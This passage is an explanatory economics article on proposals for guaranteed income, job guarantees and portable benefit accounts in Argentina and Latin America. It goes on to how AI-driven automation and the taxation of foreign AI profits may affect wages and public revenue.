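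The table leaves out the taxes that would fund the universal payment. As with the schemes in Levy Yeyati's 2017 column, those taxes can bring its net cost down to that of a withdrawn payment. A 10% tax on the earnings of all five people would move only 4.8% of total earnings between them, though the treasury would collect 10%. Delphine Prady, who co-wrote the International Monetary Fund's 2018 explainer, similarly suggested during the pandemic, in *Managing the Impact on Households*, that governments could recover the cost of a universal transfer from high earners by raising their income tax rates. The gross cost therefore overstates what people give up overall, but the state still has to collect the money, and the region's income taxes are currently too weak for that.

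### A guaranteed income for 65% of people

Eslava had said on the panel that moving to a universal basic income would mean rebuilding the whole social system and taxing the rich heavily. She and two colleagues at her university, Zambrano and Álvarez, published a rival plan for a guaranteed income in Americas Quarterly. They called a truly universal income "a bridge too far" for now. Their plan would reach the 30% of Latin Americans in poverty and the 35% at high risk of it, about 65% in total. People without income would get the full amount, and low-paid workers would get a reduced one.

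The plan depends on knowing what people earn. Every adult, including informal workers and people with no income, would have to file an income declaration, and tax agencies would get more power to check these declarations. Governments would raise income taxes, especially on capital, and remove exemptions. To protect the recovery, they could pass the tax increases during the crisis and start collecting about two years later. Until then, they would have to borrow to fund the payment or delay it.

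Eslava and her colleagues also wanted a more flexible minimum wage. In some Latin American countries the minimum wage is higher than the median income, and small firms that cannot afford it tend to hire off the books. If the transfer helped guarantee a basic living standard, the minimum wage would not have to do so alone, and firms could register workers at lower pay. But employers could also cut existing pay at the state's expense, as with the income floor in the 2017 column.

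Eslava and her colleagues expected the plan to reduce informality. Cheaper registered hiring would help, but a payment that shrinks as declared earnings rise would encourage informality, as the table shows. Which effect is stronger depends on how well tax agencies can check declarations, and Brazil's experience with self-reported income gives reason to doubt that they can do it well. Eslava and her colleagues also relied on the Finnish trial to argue that cash would not discourage work, although the employment gain there was small and its cause uncertain. They gave no amount for the payment, so it is impossible to calculate the plan's exact cost. A payment of 10% of GDP per head would cost at most 6.5% of GDP, and reductions for people with earnings would lower that figure.

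### Levy Yeyati's accounts for independent workers

Levy Yeyati's own detailed proposal of 2020 was neither a universal nor a guaranteed income. He and Luca Sartorio, a co-author of his review of employment programmes, first published it in April in *Work after COVID*, a column for the economics site VoxEU. In August he developed it in *Pospandemia* (Agosta, Ajmechet et al., 2020), a collection of 53 short essays that he edited with Soledad Guilera.

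He was concerned with the self-employed, such as plumbers, gardeners and street vendors. They made up 25% of employment in Argentina, compared with 15% in OECD countries, and their share had been growing even in good years. They earn nothing when they are ill or on holiday, and demand for their services is the first to fall in a recession. Unions won most labour benefits for employees, but the self-employed have no comparable group to negotiate for them.

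Levy Yeyati took his model from Austria, where employers pay a percentage of each worker's gross wage into an account in the worker's name. The account replaces severance pay and moves with the worker to the next job. Austria has included the self-employed since 2008. In the Argentine version, independent workers would each register a savings account, and whoever paid them would add a proportional sum each time. Workers could withdraw money only after several years of contributions and if their registered income fell below a minimum. The contributions could also cover holidays, illness, maternity and training. Because the purpose was to secure a minimum income, he suggested lower contribution rates on higher earnings, or a monthly ceiling.

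The accounts would replace the *monotributo*, which he criticised for requiring little, providing little in return and encouraging businesses to stay small. They would also replace the separate regime for higher-earning self-employed people.

Since the worker's own jobs would fund the account, the scheme would need much less tax money than a universal payment. But it would do least for those who need it most, because people who found little work would save little. Levy Yeyati named no contribution rate. At 8%, for example, a gardener who earns 100 a month would have 96 in the account after a year, before interest, and 480 after five years, which is less than five months' income. That would help in a short recession but would not support someone whose occupation had disappeared. He described the contributions as securing an income floor, but did not explain who would pay once the account was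 empty.

Contributions would also be difficult to collect. A company can add a transfer when it pays a plumber's invoice, but a street vendor has hundreds of customers who pay in cash and have no reason to send a few pesos to an account. Levy Yeyati did address the related problem of companies that present employees as independent contractors, arguing that compulsory contributions would make this less attractive, though the state would still need inspectors.

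### Salvia's guaranteed job

In the same volume the sociologist Agustín Salvia, who directs a research programme on poverty at the Universidad Católica Argentina, objected to relying on cash at all. In *El derecho universal a un trabajo mínimo garantizado*, Salvia (2020) argued that the market would not provide work for the people it already excluded, by his account at least 40% of the labour force before the pandemic. He wanted the state to guarantee a job at the legal minimum wage to anyone who asked for one, rather than use social security mainly to "calm" excluded people with assistance. Public bodies and voluntary organisations would run the work, such as caring for children and older people, cleaning up the environment or maintaining public spaces, and would also offer training.

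A job guarantee resolves one of the moral questions Levy Yeyati raised in 2017, since it pays only people who work. It also needs fewer income checks, because someone with a good job has no reason to apply. But Salvia did not estimate the cost, which would be high because the minimum wage was well above the IFE and organisers would also have to pay for supervisors, tools and premises. Many informal workers earn less than the minimum wage, so many might leave their current work for a guaranteed job. People who cannot work, or who already care for relatives full-time without pay, would still need cash.

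Lozano later proposed both paying the cost of a basic food basket to 12.1 million adults without registered employment and offering guaranteed work at the minimum wage, according to El Cronista. His team put the gross cost at 3.7% of GDP, or 3.2% after savings on food programmes. They reduced this to 2.1% by counting the taxes that recipients would pay when they spent the money. That last deduction is the least certain, because it assumes that new spending would raise output and tax receipts and not simply push up prices.

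## 2024 to 2026: "Automatizados" and the question of income when paid hours fall

The savings accounts that Levy Yeyati proposed in 2020 build up only while their owner has work. In May 2024, Editorial Planeta published *Automatizados* ("Automated"), a book about a future with less work that he wrote with Darío Judzik, an economist at the same university. They ask which good jobs will remain, what will distribute income when work becomes scarce, which human abilities machines cannot copy, and what people will do with their free time.

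"Automatizados" says that "the end of work, as we know it, is possible and probable," a passage La Voz de San Justo quoted when it published a 2024 interview Levy Yeyati gave to the news agency Noticias Argentinas. The book adds that this could be extraordinarily liberating under certain conditions. The most important is that people who work less still have an income.

### Why this wave may leave less paid work

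Levy Yeyati and Judzik think that new occupations will not make up for the jobs lost to automation this time, although new occupations did eventually appear after machines replaced workers in the past. The reason, Levy Yeyati said at an online event in May 2025, is that artificial intelligence substitutes "the function of a human worker rather than a particular task", according to the organisers' summary, *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (Georgetown Americas Institute, 2025). If a new occupation needs the same abilities as the old one, a machine can take that too. Anyone who expects new jobs to make up for the lost ones therefore has to show that they will need different abilities.

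The authors expect care, teaching, therapy and the arts to resist automation longest, and write that the worker who was muscle, then routine, then brain "will have to be heart". Levy Yeyati told Noticias Argentinas that buyers would ask for a "certificate of humanity" and pay more for human work, as they do for an authenticated painting. But demand for this work depends on customers' incomes, and a family that has just lost a salary is unlikely to hire a carer or pay extra for handmade bread.

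Artificial intelligence may also narrow the gap between workers by making the most qualified lose ground to the less qualified. Levy Yeyati called this a "Robin Hood effect" in *Opening paths to good jobs*, an interview about his return to Brookings. Suppose a firm produces 200 and pays an expert 100 and an assistant 50. With a new system the assistant can do the expert's work, so the firm pays each of them 60 and produces 240. The two wages are now equal, but their combined share of output has fallen from 75% to 50%. Levy Yeyati considered the effect a mixed blessing for this reason, and expected labour's share of output to keep falling gradually.

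One objection comes from comparative advantage, the principle that people do best to specialise in whatever they are least bad at. A contributor to an April 2026 debate in Semafor argued that people will therefore move to other jobs even as machines improve, and that new industries will emerge. That is a good reason to doubt that work will vanish, but pay could still fall. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for a dollar, and there are enough machines, few employers will pay that person much more than a dollar for the hour.

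### What the employment data show so far

The contributor to Semafor also cited early research by the AI company Anthropic, which found no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations but slower hiring of young people. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, expected much larger effects. She warned in October of a "slow-moving tsunami" that would hit labour markets, tax systems and education (Wee, 2026, *El FMI advirtió que la IA podría alterar el 40%*). Her figure of 40% refers to jobs that artificial intelligence could alter, many of which may survive with different tasks.

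At the Georgetown Americas Institute event, Levy Yeyati said he expected the losses in Latin America to fall mainly on routine, middle-skill jobs in factories, call centres and back offices. He worried about how quickly jobs would disappear as well as how many, because sudden losses could overwhelm labour institutions that are already weak.

Most Argentine businesses are far from the technological frontier. Campanario (2026), in *Las mil caras del impacto de la IA en el empleo*, contrasted employees who supposedly become 100 times as productive with the 99.9% of the Argentine economy that is experiencing the change differently. Bakker, Chen and Vasilyev (2025), writing for the International Monetary Fund, noted that informal businesses are less likely to adopt new technology because they lack the talent and scale to do so.

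Levy Yeyati accepted that informality may shield some occupations for a time. Informality also makes job losses harder to see. If a registered office worker loses a job and starts selling food on the street, statisticians still count that person as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay flat while wages and registered hours fall. Levy Yeyati therefore asked for measures of the quality of new jobs as well as the number lost. Forecasts also need to account for informality. In a study of 14 Latin American countries, Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025) adjusted existing indices of exposure to artificial intelligence for informality, wages and union coverage.

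The data so far are consistent with a slow start to the process the book predicts, but also with an ordinary reshuffling of jobs. Levy Yeyati attributed the slow start to firms still treating artificial intelligence as an accessory. He thought building a whole business around it would take longer than technologists predicted, so he regarded the effects visible at the time as barely a preview.

### When shorter hours are a gain

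Fewer paid hours can mean mass unemployment or a shorter work week. The American economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in a blog post, reported in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), that total hours are the same whether 40% of people are unemployed and the rest work full-time or everyone works three days out of five. Judzik likewise said in El Marplatense's *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo* that everyone could keep working for fewer hours, or some people could stop working while some kind of system guaranteed their basic consumption.

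Sharing the remaining hours does not preserve workers' incomes. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week for 10 an hour, and employers now need only 2,400 hours instead of 4,000. If the hours are shared equally, each person works 24 and earns 240 instead of 400. To restore the old weekly pay, the hourly wage would have to rise by two thirds, to 16.67. Higher productivity makes such a rise possible, but workers who have become easier to replace have little power to demand it. Sharing hours also does not apply to street vendors, who have no employer to shorten their week.

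In the book, Levy Yeyati and Judzik describe a "utopia of leisure" in which work becomes unpaid rather than disappearing. Levy Yeyati expected people to keep doing some of what they now do at work, and the distinction between professionals and amateurs to become less clear. He thought some would spend their lives in front of a screen or turn to religion. In 2017 he had cited the Protestant work ethic as an obstacle, but he now described it as a cultural habit that would change over time, and he pointed out that Greek philosophers and the aristocrats in Jane Austen's novels did not work for a wage.

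Austen's gentry could live without wages because they collected rent on their land, and Greek philosophers lived in a society with slaves. People who own nothing would need some other claim on what the machines produce. Levy Yeyati acknowledged that this problem was unsolved. In the 2024 interview he predicted more leisure "if" society solves the problem of income distribution, and later answered a question about free time "always supposing" that the economic problem people now solve by working had been solved.

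### Who would pay

The last chapter of *Automatizados*, "El paraíso tan temido" ("The paradise so feared"), discusses universal income and how it challenges a culture built around work. Judzik told a radio programme, in remarks that El Marplatense published, that the problem was how to secure most people's consumption. He proposed a universal basic income funded from part of the profits that the new technologies generate, but did not name an amount or a tax rate.

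Levy Yeyati has been more cautious in interviews. "Labor income is the key distribution channel," he said in the Brookings interview. "Until we find another sustainable way to distribute income, we need to preserve it." He wanted education and training to prepare people for work that complements artificial intelligence. He also warned of the "Turing trap", in which firms use inferior technology to cut costs without raising productivity.

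That trap is a problem for Judzik's plan too. If a firm replaces a worker who costs 100 with a system that costs 95, the worker loses 100 and the firm gains 5. Even a tax that took the whole gain would replace only a twentieth of the lost wage. Taxing the profits from technology works best when the technology is much cheaper or better than the people it replaces.

Fast growth would make redistribution less urgent. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog where Tabarrok writes, points out that workers can earn more in total from a smaller share of a much larger economy. In its example, output per head would grow by 2% a year without artificial intelligence, and workers would receive 60% of output. If their share instead fell to 40% over ten years, output per head would have to grow by about 6.2% a year for them to end up with the same income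 as without AI, or by 4.1% to keep their income from falling.

Such growth is conceivable in a country that owns the technology, but Levy Yeyati did not expect it to solve Argentina's problems. He told Noticias Argentinas that artificial intelligence could help farming, manufacturing and the software industry, but that "AI will not make us rich". He said it could even make Argentina poorer if advanced economies adopted it while Argentina still did not. Even if total income grows, higher pay for engineers does not support a dismissed telephone operator.

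### Taxing profits earned abroad

For a Latin American state, the greater difficulty with Judzik's plan is that many of the companies that profit most from artificial intelligence are foreign. An invented example illustrates the effect on tax revenue. An Argentine call centre pays wages of 100, and the state takes 30% of wages and of local profits. An Argentine client might then replace the call centre with a foreign AI service that costs 40, or a foreign client might automate the work in its own country.

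| Situation | Wages in Argentina | Extra local profit | Payment to foreign AI company | Argentine tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Argentine client buys AI service | 0 | 60 | 40 | 18 |
| Foreign client automates at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the Argentine client automates, tax revenue falls by 12 just as the workers start to need help. The state could raise its tax on the client's extra profit, but even taking all 60 would not replace wages of 100. The other 40 goes to a foreign company, and under the usual international rules a country can tax such a company's business profits only if the company has an office or another fixed base there. The government could instead tax the payment itself, and a 10% levy would bring in 4 unless the company raised its price to cover it. When the foreign client automates, no payment leaves Argentina, so there is nothing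 to levy.

The example leaves out new jobs for the workers and lower prices for customers, which would both reduce the loss. A government can also charge value added tax when residents buy AI subscriptions for their own use. But businesses can usually deduct the value added tax on their purchases, so the tax raises little from a firm that replaces its staff.

Taxes on labour are at risk in rich countries as well. According to Brookings' *Future tax policy*, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Latin American governments collect relatively little personal income tax, as the regional figures show, but social security contributions still depend on registered wages and would shrink if automation pushed people into informal work.

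Economic models can make a universal basic income look easier to fund than it would be in Argentina. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines whether public capture of the profits from artificial intelligence could pay for one. It assumes the worst case for workers, in which automation replaces labour and creates no new kinds of job. If the payment is affordable in that case, it should also be affordable in better conditions. But a government can only spend profits it can tax, and for a country that imports the technology, this may be a tighter constraint than the lack of new jobs.

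Some governments in the region are giving up tax revenue to attract data centres. In *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush*, published in Americas Quarterly, Levy Yeyati described these tax incentives, along with investments such as Google's $850 million in Uruguay and Amazon's $5 billion in Mexico. He wanted governments to set rules that would secure better terms. A data centre is at least a physical asset that the host country can tax, but a government that asks for too much may lose it to a neighbour.

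A regional agreement would reduce that competition. In *Estados fragmentados*, an August 2026 opinion piece for the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes, Gutiérrez called universal basic income an unrealistic answer for states on the periphery and asked for a joint response to the global technology monopoly. Latin American countries would bargain better together, but they would still need either cooperation from the companies' home countries or taxes on local sales and payments, which do not require that cooperation.

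### The interview of April 2026

In April 2026 Levy Yeyati put the question of income more bluntly. He told El Cronista that he was no prophet of doom, and that tasks would change and people would work fewer hours but "keep doing things". He then asked where income would come from if there were ever fewer paid hours. He complained that nobody wanted to have that debate except "techno-billionaires" such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

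This is largely fair as a criticism of governments, but economists had not ignored the subject. Eslava and Lozano had both proposed income support plans but had not found a government willing to adopt them.

Levy Yeyati raised two possibilities, more public goods or some other kind of transfer "with some type of conditions". He did not say what the conditions would be, but any condition beyond residence would mean the payment was not a universal basic income. Requiring recipients to look for work would make little sense if there were too few jobs. It would be easier to defend requiring them to study or care for relatives, although officials would have to verify that people who leave few records were doing so.

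More public goods would reduce how much cash people need. Free health care, transport and child care are worth most to people who would otherwise go without them, and these services employ the teachers and carers whose work Levy Yeyati expects to last. But the services do not cover food or rent, and the state has to fund them from the same limited taxes. He also recalled his old plan for a universal old-age allowance, but did not propose extending it to people of working age.

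Levy Yeyati warned that countries that did not face the question within ten years would be caught "offside". He said governments were avoiding it, even more so since politics had moved towards libertarian and conservative positions. He also criticised Argentina for debating labour reform without discussing training for the jobs that would remain. At Georgetown a year earlier, he had called for stronger safety nets and portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs, as the accounts he proposed in 2020 would have. Those measures would help someone between jobs but would not make up for a permanent fall in paid hours.

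In October 2026 La Nación interviewed him about a new novel set in the Argentine crisis of 2001. He said the key issue in artificial intelligence was alignment, the problem of making systems act as people intend.

Judzik compared Argentina's delay to countries putting off action on climate change. He thought slow adoption would give the country a few years to think, but that its workers, who have less training on average, would be more vulnerable when the technology arrived. Those extra years are more likely to help a shop in Buenos Aires than a call centre with clients in Spain or the United States, because those clients decide when to automate.
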